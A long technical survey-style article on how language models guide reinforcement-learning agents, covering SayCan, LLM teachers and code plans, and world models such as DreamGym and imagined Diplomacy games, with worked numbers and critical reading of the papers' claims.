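A language model that knows nothing about the robot can give useless instructions. If someone has spilled a drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan. The system limits the model to a list of skills the robot has learned, such as "find a sponge", and gives each skill two scores. The language model estimates the probability that the skill is a sensible next step, given the instruction and the skills used so far. A value function, a network that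 predicts future reward, estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current situation. Its training reward was 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, so the predicted reward, without discounting, is a probability of success.

The robot chooses the skill with the highest product:

score = P(useful | instruction, earlier skills) × P(succeeds | current situation)

The scores are multiplied because a skill makes progress only if it is the right one and succeeds. Suppose a person asks for an apple and none is in view (the numbers are illustrative).

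| Skill | Useful | Feasible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find a sponge | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If the robot used only the language model's score, it would try to pick up an apple that isn't there, but using the product makes it look for one first. Once the apple is in view, the two scores for picking it up might rise to 0.70 and 0.80, which gives a product of 0.56, so the robot reaches for the apple. The process repeats until the system selects "done".

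Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills and tested the system on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. It performed nearly twice as well as versions without the feasibility scores. These scores were not always exact, because some skills used a policy trained by imitation, while the value function that scored them came from a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning.

SayCan handles infeasible instructions better than instructions the robot tries and fails to carry out. After each skill, the program adds the skill's name to the list of earlier skills, even if the attempt failed. If the robot drops the apple, the list given to the language model still includes picking it up, so the model may give a low usefulness score to doing so again. The robot also selects a new skill only when the current one ends, so a change in the kitchen can make an instruction outdated while the robot is still following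 it.

### Plans written as code

Language models are too slow to consult at every movement of a robot arm. *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Werner, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-iTeach, in which the model writes its plan as Python code before training. The model breaks the task into steps and, for each step, writes one function that calculates the next movement and another that checks whether the step still applies. The program can therefore follow the state of the task without querying the model again.

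The agent, a simulated robot arm, receives corrections from this code instead of subgoals. At each step, the agent proposes a movement, and the program compares its direction with that of the code's movement. If the angle between them is small enough, the arm carries out the agent's movement and the program marks it as good. Otherwise, the arm carries out the code's movement. The agent learns without a reward, by imitating the recorded movements, and corrections have more weight when they are rare. In an episode of 100 steps with 10 corrections, each correction has a weight of 10.

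The code does not account for object sizes or the arm's joint limits, so some of its plans cannot work. Werner and colleagues discard any episode that runs past a time limit, which keeps the agent from imitating attempts that got stuck. The agent did better than one trained on a fixed set of the code's demonstrations, and matched or beat a method that used a human teacher. These tests were all in simulation.

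### Subgoals for an agent that is still learning

SayCan's robot already has its skills, but the agent in SGRL, Qi and colleagues' system for Craftax-Classic, learns its skills while it receives goals. Conditioning the policy on the goals helped little by itself in the first two million steps, apparently because the agent had not yet learned to act on them. So Qi and colleagues added a mask that rules out actions unrelated to any current goal.

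The mask blocks actions that the language model didn't recommend, but its strength changes during training. Each of these actions remains available with probability ξ, which starts at 1, falls smoothly to 0 by 40% of the way through training, and returns to 1 by 80%. The agent can take only the recommended actions when ξ is 0, but it has all its actions at the start and end of training, which limits the damage from a bad recommendation. For example, if the language model leaves sleep out of its recommendations for finding iron, a strict mask prevents the agent from sleeping even when it is tired.

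After ten million steps, SGRL scored 43.9% with its adaptive mask, 40.0% without a mask, and 38.5% with a strict mask that did not adapt. The strict mask helped early in training but seems to have held the agent back later. The difference between the last two scores is small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that a strict mask is worse than none is weak.

*Words as Beacons* (2024) tests three ways of stating a subgoal: as a position relative to the agent, as an object, or as a sentence that the language model writes. It queries the model only during training, so the finished agent can work without it.

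### Copying a teacher's actions

A language model can also serve as a temporary teacher that recommends actions. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this approach because language models are slow and expensive to run as agents and lack specialised skill at a particular task. Their method, LLM4Teach, trains a small student policy to minimise

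L = L_RL + λ D(π_T, π_θ)

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and D measures how far the student's action probabilities π_θ are from the teacher's, π_T. The weight λ starts high, so the student mostly copies. As λ falls, the environment's reward has more influence and the student can abandon advice that does not work. If λ stayed high, the student would keep paying a penalty for correcting its teacher's mistakes. According to the summary in the public code repository of ZJLAB-AMMI, the student surpassed its teacher after further training.

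Calculating π_T takes a lot of computation. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) points out that LLM4Teach queries the language model once for each possible action. In Crafter, that would mean 17 queries for every new situation.

SAGE, a system from Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, asks a vision-language model for a single action, and only when the student is unsure. It measures uncertainty by the normalised entropy of the student's policy,

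Ĥ = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) / log |A|

where |A| is the number of actions. With four equally likely actions, Ĥ is 1. If one action has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, Ĥ is 0.12. When Ĥ exceeds a threshold, the agent carries out the teacher's suggestion and later trains to imitate it. It learns from its own actions with PPO. Across six small environments, SAGE queried the teacher on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps.

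The table shows average returns over three runs, using each run's best result. The final column measures the trained student without any help.

| Task | Teacher | PPO without a teacher | Teacher acting alone | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match five cards in a row | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Make 12 from two cards | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Make 12 from two cards | Gemma 3-27B | 0.000 | −3.400 | 10.000 |
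| Fetch an object | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 |
| Cross a gap in lava | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 |
| Cross a gap in lava | Random actions | 0.945 | – | 0.000 |

A teacher's own score seems to be a poor guide to how well it teaches. Matching cards earns a reward only after five correct choices in a row, so a teacher that chose correctly half the time would succeed in about 3% of attempts. It would score poorly as an agent, but the student could still learn from its occasional successes. In the lava task, by contrast, PPO already succeeded without advice, and advice from Qwen made the result worse. Random advice prevented any success.

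Wrong advice can also stop the student from asking for more, because copying a mistake lowers the student's entropy and may make it confident while it still performs badly. Bonetta and colleagues tried to counter this by giving more weight to suggestions that had led to higher returns than expected, but this made no consistent difference. When the agent carried out the suggestions without also learning to imitate them, performance collapsed on nearly every task, even with a rule-based teacher in place of the language model.

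### GuidedSAC and its guarantee

That collapse happens because PPO improves a policy using actions the policy chose itself, so SAGE leaves the teacher's actions out of the PPO update. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, can learn from stored experience no matter where it came from. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuidedSAC, which uses this property to learn from advice without imitation.

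1. One language model, the advisor, examines the agent's latest attempt as numbers and images. It decides whether to intervene in the next one.
2. A second model, the coder, turns the advice into a small program of rules.
3. At each step of an intervention, the program produces a correction Δa, and the agent carries out a + Δa instead of its own action a.
4. The agent stores the result with the rest of its experience and trains on it as usual.

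For example, if a policy chooses an acceleration of 0.1 for a car and the program adds 0.7, the car accelerates at 0.8.

Ma, Pu and colleagues prove that training still converges to the best policy under one condition. Let V(s) be the expected future return from state s, including SAC's bonus for varied actions. Each update produces a policy at least as good as the behaviour that generated the data, which includes the interventions. If this guided behaviour is at least as good as the agent's current policy in every state, then

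V_new(s) ≥ V_guided(s) ≥ V_current(s)

and the agent never gets worse. The advice does not have to be optimal, only better than what the agent would do by itself. If the advice is worse, the second inequality fails and the update may improve on the guided behaviour while falling below the current policy.

Ma, Pu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because the advisor can always decline to intervene. But the advisor bases its decision on a recent recording and cannot compare returns in every state. The proof also assumes exact updates, while the working system estimates values with neural networks. The proof is best read as an account of which advice is safe, and it doesn't guarantee that a language model will give such advice.

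In a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, ordinary SAC learned to stand still, which avoided the penalty for accelerating. With a bonus from random network distillation, the agent found a successful route after 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC intervened only between steps 50,000 and 53,000 and received high rewards immediately afterwards. The policy kept the program's simple rocking strategy after the interventions ended.

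For a simulated humanoid with 17 joints, the program intervened between steps 700,000 and 800,000, suggesting a regular swinging motion for the legs. GuidedSAC's reward rose more slowly than ordinary SAC's early in training, but climbed sharply after step 700,000 and finished higher. The guided humanoid ran on two legs, while the one trained with ordinary SAC balanced on one leg and took small, quick hops.

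The best time to intervene depends on the task. When Ma, Pu and colleagues set the timing by hand for the car, starting after 5,000 steps worked better than starting later. A brief intervention added too little useful data, and a long one kept the agent from finding better routes of its own. The humanoid, however, had to keep its balance before advice about its legs could help.

### Correcting an agent at critical moments

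In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Yan and Yang, 2025), GPT-4o reads the history of an agent that has stopped improving. It marks the states in which the choice of action matters most, such as when the ball approaches the paddle in Pong, and suggests a better action for each. A program stores the suggestions in a table, and the agent follows them whenever it reaches one of those states during further training. GPT-4o can also assign a reward to what the agent does in those states.

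| Task | Gain from suggested actions | Gain from added rewards | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 7.6% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Two-legged walker | 4.5% | 8.7% | 15.6% |
| Four-legged ant | 2.7% | 4.0% | 6.6% |

The gains are calculated from the published scores, relative to PPO without the language model. Rewards helped more than suggested actions in all three tasks and in Pong. One plausible reason is that a suggested action replaces the agent's own choice, whereas a reward evaluates whatever the agent does. Combining the two worked best everywhere, so they seem to provide different information.

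### Advice from memory

Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, store a language model's advice so that the agent rarely has to query the model. Before training, the model provides subgoals and fragments of plans, which the program stores in a memory graph. The program later adds the agent's own successful attempts. It queries the model again only if the memory has given no useful guidance for several episodes in a row.

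The stored plans change how strongly the agent learns from each action. PPO multiplies its update by the advantage A, which estimates how much better an action turned out than the agent's average behaviour in that state. With sparse rewards, A is close to zero for most of early training. Nourzad and Joe-Wong replace it with

Ã = A + ξU

where ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. The utility U is high if the action resembles part of a stored plan that led to a large reward and had a similar goal. It is a product of three numbers: the plan's estimated reward, the overlap between the goals and the similarity of the behaviour. If these are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, then U is 0.4. With A at 0.02 and ξ at 0.5, the shaped advantage is 0.22, which gives the agent a much clearer signal.

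On DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, this method succeeded in 95.3% of new test layouts. LLM4Teach, with continuous supervision, succeeded in 97.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On FrozenLake, a grid with holes in the ice, the stored advice sped up learning but did not change the final return.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that the method preserves PPO's convergence guarantees because the reward stays the same and the effect of U becomes negligible as A grows more reliable. They don't prove this, and the claim about U has a gap. Once a policy is nearly optimal, the actions it takes are no better than its average, so their advantages are close to zero again. A wrong plan in the memory could then still pull the policy away from the optimum unless ξ shrinks. The system can also reuse a wrong plan many times, although it removes plans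 that the agent rarely consults.

### Instructions from a person

In all these systems, the language model selects what to recommend. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023), a person writes the instruction and the language model identifies which actions fit it. The paper studies cooperative games in which several conventions work equally well. An agent trained by trial and error may settle on a convention that no person would guess.

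Their simplest game has two players, Alice and Bob, and five balls worth +1 or −1. Alice sees the values and says a number, and Bob, who sees nothing, takes a ball or quits. After Bob takes a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1. A person tells Bob, "I should select the same number as my partner." GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, reads this sentence and Alice's latest number, and its predictions become a prior p(a), a probability for each of Bob's actions before any learning. Bob chooses the action with the highest value of

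Q(a) + λ log p(a)

where Q(a) is the return he has learned to expect and λ is 0.25. Suppose Alice says 3, and under two different conventions Bob could expect a return of 1 from either ball 3 or ball 1. If the prior gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.05, their scores are 0.91 and 0.25, so Bob takes ball 3.

If Alice then repeats the number, no good balls remain. Taking ball 3 would now lose a point and scores −1.09, while quitting, which has a prior of 0.05, scores −0.75. Bob therefore quits, although the instruction does not cover quitting and GPT-J could not determine when to quit. The prior decides between equally good conventions, and the reward can outweigh it when following the instruction would lose points. In all ten training runs, the pair learned the convention that a person would expect.

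Hu and Sadigh also tested the method in Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and exchange hints about colour or rank. One instruction made colour hints mean "play this card", and another gave that meaning to rank hints. Before training, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether each action fitted the instruction and stored all 3,852 yes-or-no answers. They reduced λ as training went on. The agents learned the requested conventions and, when playing with each other, scored about as well as agents trained without instructions.

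Ten people then played with the agents, for a maximum score of 25.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person not told the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person told the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The instruction helped only when both partners knew it. The averages are rough because each condition had ten games, but the gap between 7.8 and 18.7 is large.

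Training also corrected many of the language model's errors. With a simpler wording of the instruction, GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers about 3% of the time, mostly in the cases covered by "otherwise". Agents trained on these answers still cooperated almost perfectly with agents trained on correct ones, losing about 0.05 points. When Hu and Sadigh reversed answers at random, the agents' scores did not fall noticeably until 10% to 15% of the answers were wrong.

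An instruction helped very little when it was added only after training. When the researchers added the prior to a finished agent without training it further, the agent's scores with instructed partners rose by less than 0.2 points, and its play with copies of itself got worse.

### Demonstrations written by a language model

Demonstrations show an agent every action in a task from start to finish. People usually provide them, which is expensive. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write programs to play tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and recorded the runs. The simplest program worked on the first attempt, while the program for the longest task needed about six rounds of corrections from the researchers. Some programs walked in circles or alternated between the same few actions.

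The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return Q(o, a) of each action a for an observation o and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Kadkol and Wong's first method trains this network on the successful recorded runs before the agent starts to play. The program also guides exploration during training. At the start, the agent follows the program on 25% of steps, acts at random on another 25% and takes the action with the highest estimate on the rest. The first two shares each fall to 2.5% over the first fifth of training. On three tasks with keys and doors, this method produced large early gains, while an unaided DQN stayed near zero for most of training.

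Such an agent also inherits the program's bad habits. The second method, value warmstart, therefore teaches it which situations are promising without teaching it which actions to take. A network first learns to imitate the program from 200 recorded runs. It then plays another 200 episodes, and a second network learns to predict the return V(o) that followed each observation. Finally, the DQN starts with

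Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a

so it might value standing at an unlocked door at 0.6 and standing in an empty corner at 0.2, but has no initial preference between turning left and turning right. Failed runs are useful here too, because they show which situations tend to end badly.

Kadkol and Wong measured the effect of flawed demonstrations. They started with a correct program for fetching a key, unlocking a door and picking up a box in the next room, and replaced one or two of its eight parts with random actions. The table gives approximate returns for four of the cases with one part replaced.

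| Part replaced with random actions | Program alone | Agent with value warmstart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | 0.88 | About 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Walking to the box | 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

The agent clearly surpassed its teacher when the program could not walk reliably to the door or the box. The other two faults left little room for improvement, because random actions beside a key or a door soon succeed. When the program had both walking faults, the agent levelled off at about 0.6, and results varied widely between runs. The unaided DQN stayed near zero throughout.

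Agents trained directly on the flawed program's actions started well because they reproduced what the program could do. Their returns then collapsed to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps, as new experience overwrote the imitated behaviour before the agents had learned a replacement. When the program had a single fault, returns recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps. Value warmstart avoided the collapse. The comparison does not show how much of value warmstart's advantage over the unaided DQN came from the initial values, because the aided agents also followed the program on some exploratory steps.

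The researchers created the faults in this experiment by inserting random actions. A language model's errors are often systematic, as when a program circles the same room forever, and an agent that repeats them does not succeed by luck. In a separate test of the first method, Kadkol and Wong wrote programs by hand to imitate the quality of real model output. On the key, door and box task, the worst program reacted only to the square directly ahead and could not keep the steps in order. The agent that learned from it levelled off at a return of about 0.1.

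## Can an agent learn from experience that a language model imagines?

A demonstration written as a program has to run in the game before the agent can learn from it, but a language model can also take the place of the game. The agent sends the model an action, and the model returns the next state and a reward. Repeating this exchange produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that never took place in the real environment. In Crafter, for example, the agent might choose "collect wood", and the model would return a state in which the player holds one piece of wood, along with a reward of 1 point.

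Training on imagined experience is older than large language models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, divides the method into collecting real experience, fitting a model to it, and improving the policy on rollouts from that model. DreamerV3 and DLLM both work this way, and their world models learn the environment from scratch. A pretrained language model already has general knowledge, such as what usually happens after someone clicks "Add to cart", so it may need less experience of the particular environment. The systems below use a language model's own predictions as the experience. Language models can also write a world as code, and Genie 3 generates one as interactive video.

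### How errors compound

Suppose the model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that a rollout of T steps contains no error is then pᵀ. At 98% accuracy and 30 steps,

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so about 55% of the rollouts contain no error and 45% contain at least one.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
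| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 81.7% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 4.2% |

Real errors are rarely independent. The model bases each prediction on its earlier ones, so one mistake makes others more likely. If the model fails to remove wood from the inventory after the agent builds a table, the agent can then make a pickaxe from wood it has already used, and earn a reward for it. But when errors cluster in a few rollouts, more rollouts are free of errors than if the same number of errors were independent. Some errors also do no harm, such as a wrong description of distant grass.

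Shorter rollouts contain fewer errors. *Physical AI* gives the example of MBPO, an earlier method that starts short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited. But a short rollout may end before a sparse reward arrives.

### Do imagined plans work in the real environment?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well language models can simulate text environments. They recorded GPT-4o's successful and failed runs in four environments, with 70,000 runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 40,000 in each of the other three. They then trained small language models on these recordings to predict the environment's next response.

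To test whole rollouts, Li and colleagues had seven language-model agents attempt tasks inside the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they acted there from the start. A ratio of 1 means that actions chosen inside the model succeeded as often as actions chosen in the real environment. The table gives averages over the seven agents for a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5.

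| Environment | Next response exactly right | Success in real environment | Success inside model | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

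The TextWorld results show why per-step accuracy can be misleading. The model's accuracy was 70.6%. If its errors were independent, only about 3% of ten-step rollouts would be entirely correct, yet 91.6% of the replayed runs succeeded. Several sentences can describe the same state, but the exact-match test accepts only one of them. In WebShop, the model had to invent search results, and many did not match the shop's actual products. When Li and colleagues started GPT-4o's rollouts with real search results, the ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

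An average can also hide rewards for plans that don't work. GPT-4o mini succeeded in every TextWorld task inside the model, but only 69.4% of those runs succeeded when replayed. The high ratios for household and science tasks are also partly due to the model starting with a full description of the scene, including details hidden from the agent.

The models needed training to reach this accuracy. After seeing three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77.0% of the responses exactly on household tasks and 73.1% on science tasks, the best results of any prompted model. In the three more structured environments, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 training runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules. WebShop needed about 70,000 runs. The household model also remained reliable in new layouts and new types of room, so it had done more than memorise rooms.

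A model trained on recordings of GPT-4o also predicts the consequences of weak agents' actions less well, because these agents take odd actions that rarely appear in the recordings. This matters for reinforcement learning, since an agent is usually weak at the start of training. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o mini, which was not among the four, the mixture raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. But across the four agents missing from the recordings, the success rate of replayed runs only rose from 33.3% to 33.7%.

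*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses images to measure more directly how much wrong predictions reduce an agent's success. Its agent, Agima, proposes a move, generates an image of the result, and uses that image to choose the next move. It then carries out the whole series of moves in the real environment. In one experiment, the agent saw the real screen only once every five moves. The researchers compared its success when it used its own images with its success when it was given correct images of the same moves.

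| Task | Agima's own images | Correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 40% | 43% |
| Pacman | 37% | 81% |
| Maze | 40% | 69% |
| Pushing a block into position | 18% | 47% |

Prediction errors lowered the agent's success rate by 29 to 44 percentage points in three of the tasks and by very little in Sokoban. The imagined images still helped a lot. Replacing them with blank ones reduced success to between 0% and 8%, and a separately trained agent that planned five moves without images did worse on every task than the agent that used imagined images. Success also fell when the gaps between real observations were longer. In the maze, it dropped from 40% with a real image every five moves to 21% with one every ten, and to 3% with none after the start.

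### DreamGym

These tests measure whether plans transfer, but an agent in training also changes its behaviour in response to the model's rewards. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built DreamGym to train agents this way, as described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. The agents are language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Real websites are poorly suited to training them because each step is slow, some actions (such as deleting an item) can't be undone, and there is often no reliable way to reset a site between attempts.

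In DreamGym, an "experience model" based on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, takes the place of the environment. Training proceeds as follows.

1. The agent receives a task and a text description of the current state, and chooses an action.
2. The program searches a store of past experience for the steps most similar to this state and action.
3. The experience model reads these examples, the task and the history of the attempt. It writes out its reasoning about what the action would do.
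4. It then returns the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.
5. After a batch of attempts, a standard algorithm, PPO or GRPO, updates the agent.
6. The experience model writes new tasks based on those for which the agent had mixed results, and the cycle repeats.

The states are deliberately abstract. For a shopping site, the experience model lists the products and buttons on a page and leaves out the HTML. It therefore has much less text to predict and fewer chances to make errors unrelated to the task. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent can learn from an unrealistic environment if the experience is varied and informative and the consequences follow from the actions.

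The experience model learns from recordings of real runs, many of them public. Another language model adds an explanation R of why action a in state s led to the next state s′. Training then minimises

−log P(R | s, a, c) − log P(s′ | s, a, R, c)

where c is the other information in the prompt. The first term teaches the model to explain the consequences of an action, and the second to predict the next state from that explanation. If the agent tries to click a button that isn't on the page, for instance, the model can work out that the click fails before it describes the result.

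The store of examples starts with real experience, and DreamGym adds imagined experience during training. This keeps the examples close to what the agent is doing. It could also let a mistaken prediction serve as an example for later predictions, although Chen and colleagues did not test for this separately.

To choose tasks in step 6, the program calculates the variance of the rewards from n attempts at the same task:

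V = (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average. With eight attempts, V is 0 if all of them fail or all succeed, 0.11 if one succeeds, and 0.25, the maximum, if four succeed. A high value indicates a task that the agent can do but has not mastered. Mixed results also suit GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. Unlike learning progress, however, V stays high for a task that depends on luck. It would also be high if the experience model gave rewards inconsistently.

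### What DreamGym's agents could do

Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents in three real environments: WebShop, ALFWorld and a smaller version of WebArena, the set of web tasks that AgentHER also used. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over three language models and two algorithms.

| Training | Real steps for the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
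| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

Agents trained only on imagined experience did nearly as well as those trained on real experience in WebShop and somewhat worse in ALFWorld. A short period of training in the real environment afterwards made up the difference. This combination beat real training alone in nine of the twelve comparisons across the two environments and was slightly worse in the other three.

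Chen and colleagues describe the WebArena result as a improvement of more than 30%, which is a relative figure. DreamGym's success rates ranged from 9.1% to 14.5%, which was 2.7 to 7.8 percentage points higher than the same algorithm achieved in the real environment. Chen and colleagues also write in one passage that the success rates themselves were above 30%, which contradicts their own results. The real-environment baseline was easy to beat, because WebArena is poorly suited to reinforcement learning and training on 80,000 real steps produced agents no better than those that imitated recorded runs. But DreamGym took only a fifth to a third as much training effort on WebArena, counting both the time to collect experience and the computation.

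Chen and colleagues also report that DreamGym followed by a short period of real training did more than 40% better than training entirely in the real environment. That figure is also a relative gain, and it matches only the WebArena results. The average gain was 6.0 points in WebShop, 1.4 in ALFWorld and 5.8 in WebArena.

The zero in the table covers only the agent's own steps. The experience model needed real recordings, though not very many. 10,000 recorded steps were enough for an 8-billion-parameter experience model to train a WebShop agent to a success rate above 50%. *Physical AI* recommends that any evaluation of imagined learning include the resources used for data, model training and rollouts. By that standard, DreamGym seems to need more than the table shows.

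Removing parts of the system showed how much each contributed.

| Version | WebShop | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without retrieved experience | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without new tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |
| Without reasoning | 55.8% | 7.3% |

On WebArena, removing either the reasoning or the new tasks lowered the agent's performance to about that of an agent trained in the real environment. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 100 imagined runs. Without reasoning, the states were less informative and contained more factual errors. Without the history of the attempt, the states were less consistent from one step to the next.

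Some of what the agents learned carried over to other sites. An agent trained in an imagined WebShop did better on WebArena than one trained to imitate WebArena runs, and the same held with the two sites swapped. Neither of the agents trained on imagined sites did well at the household tasks in ALFWorld.

### Imagined runs as training examples

Li and colleagues used a simpler method, imitation, to compare imagined and real data. They trained an agent on 1,000 successful runs from the real environment, 1,000 from the world model, or a mixture. In SciWorld, the imagined runs were as useful as the real ones, and combining 1,000 of each was better than using either alone. The results in WebShop were similar.

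The world models had themselves learned from many more than 1,000 real runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imagined runs can be similar in quality to real ones, but weak evidence that they reduce the need for real experience. They are more likely to reduce it if one world model serves many agents and tasks.

An agent can also learn to predict its environment without training on imagined rollouts. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a language-model agent first acts in the real environment and then practises predicting the result of each action. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if its embedding is close enough to that of the real next state, and 0 otherwise. ELLM makes the same kind of comparison between captions and goals. Prediction errors do not compound, because every prediction starts from a real history.

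This practice alone raised the agent's success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%, although the agent never received a reward for completing a task. After further training with the task's reward, it reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for an agent without the practice. On a set of customer-service tasks, the corresponding figures were 43.7% and 38.0%.

How the agent learns to predict seems to matter. When the researchers trained it to reproduce the exact wording of the next state, its success in ALFWorld fell to 2.8%, and after training with the task reward it did no better than an agent without the prediction training (80.4%). Li and colleagues improved their agent with exact prediction, but they also trained it to imitate successful runs between the prediction training and reinforcement learning. The imitation may have restored whatever the prediction training had damaged.

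### Other players

In all these environments, nothing happens unless the agent acts. Predicting the next state is much harder when other people are deciding what to do at the same time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets to capture supply centres on a map of Europe. The players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. The rules determine the next board exactly once everyone's orders are known.

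Ni and colleagues trained language models on records of games between people. In one condition, the model received every player's orders and only had to apply the rules. In the other, it received only one player's orders and also had to predict those of the other six, as an agent must when it is deciding what to do.

| Measure (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
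|---|---|---|
| Next board exactly right | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Score for pieces after five steps, correct board shown at each step | 97.9% | 86.5% |
| Score for pieces after five steps, model continues from its own predictions | 94.1% | 55.4% |

The score for pieces is lenient because most pieces stay where they are, so predicting no change at all scored 81.5% for a single step. The last two rows show compounding error. Continuing from its own predictions lowered the model's score by only 3.8 points with all orders known, but by 31.1 points without them, because a wrong guess about one player's move changed the board on which the model based its next guess.

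More capable models did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Sol, which Ni and colleagues prompted but did not train, predicted 40.5% of the boards exactly when given all the orders and 7.5% without them. Asking it to predict the other players' behaviour as well raised the 7.5% to 11.9%.

### Why plans look better inside the model

Ni and colleagues then had an agent play ten rounds with each language model simulating the game, and replayed its orders in the real game. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres as it had at the start. When the models were given only the agent's orders, it succeeded more often in the games simulated by the trained models and GPT-6 Sol than when it played the real game. When replayed in the real game, the orders from those simulations did far worse than orders chosen during real play.

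Part of this drop is unsurprising, because the agent chose its orders for imagined boards and a fixed list of orders cannot adapt when the real opponents do something else. But the high success rate inside the model is a separate error, and a person who judged the agent by its imagined games would overestimate it.

Selecting the best-looking option makes the overestimate worse. In another test, the agent considered several sets of orders each turn, and the language model predicted the board that would follow each one. When the agent had more options, the predicted gain from the one it chose was larger, but the real gain hardly changed. Random error alone would produce some of this effect. Suppose ten plans are equally good and the model's estimates have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one supply centre. The highest estimate will then be about 1.5 centres too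 high on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error.

With all orders known, the choice among ten options was almost as good as one made with the real rules, so the method works when the predictions are accurate enough. Li and colleagues also found that predictions helped in WebShop, where a purchase ends the attempt. Before buying, their agents used the world model to predict the outcome, and they kept shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two of these checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but with up to 50, it rose only to 25.6%.

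### Learning from imagined games of Diplomacy

The imagined games still had some use for training, even though they predicted the other players poorly. Ni and colleagues trained a small policy to imitate the agent's orders in successful games. Some of these were played in the real game, and others were generated by a language model that was given only the agent's orders. They measured success in the real game by the same standard as before.

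| Training data | Success | Average change in supply centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 imagined games | 43.0% | −0.62 |
| 1,000 real games | 47.5% | −0.58 |
| 2,000 imagined games | 47.5% | −0.48 |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games | 53.5% | −0.29 |
| 2,000 real games | 54.0% | −0.23 |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to the real ones helped almost as much as adding 1,000 more real games. By themselves, 2,000 imagined games were only as useful as 1,000 real ones.

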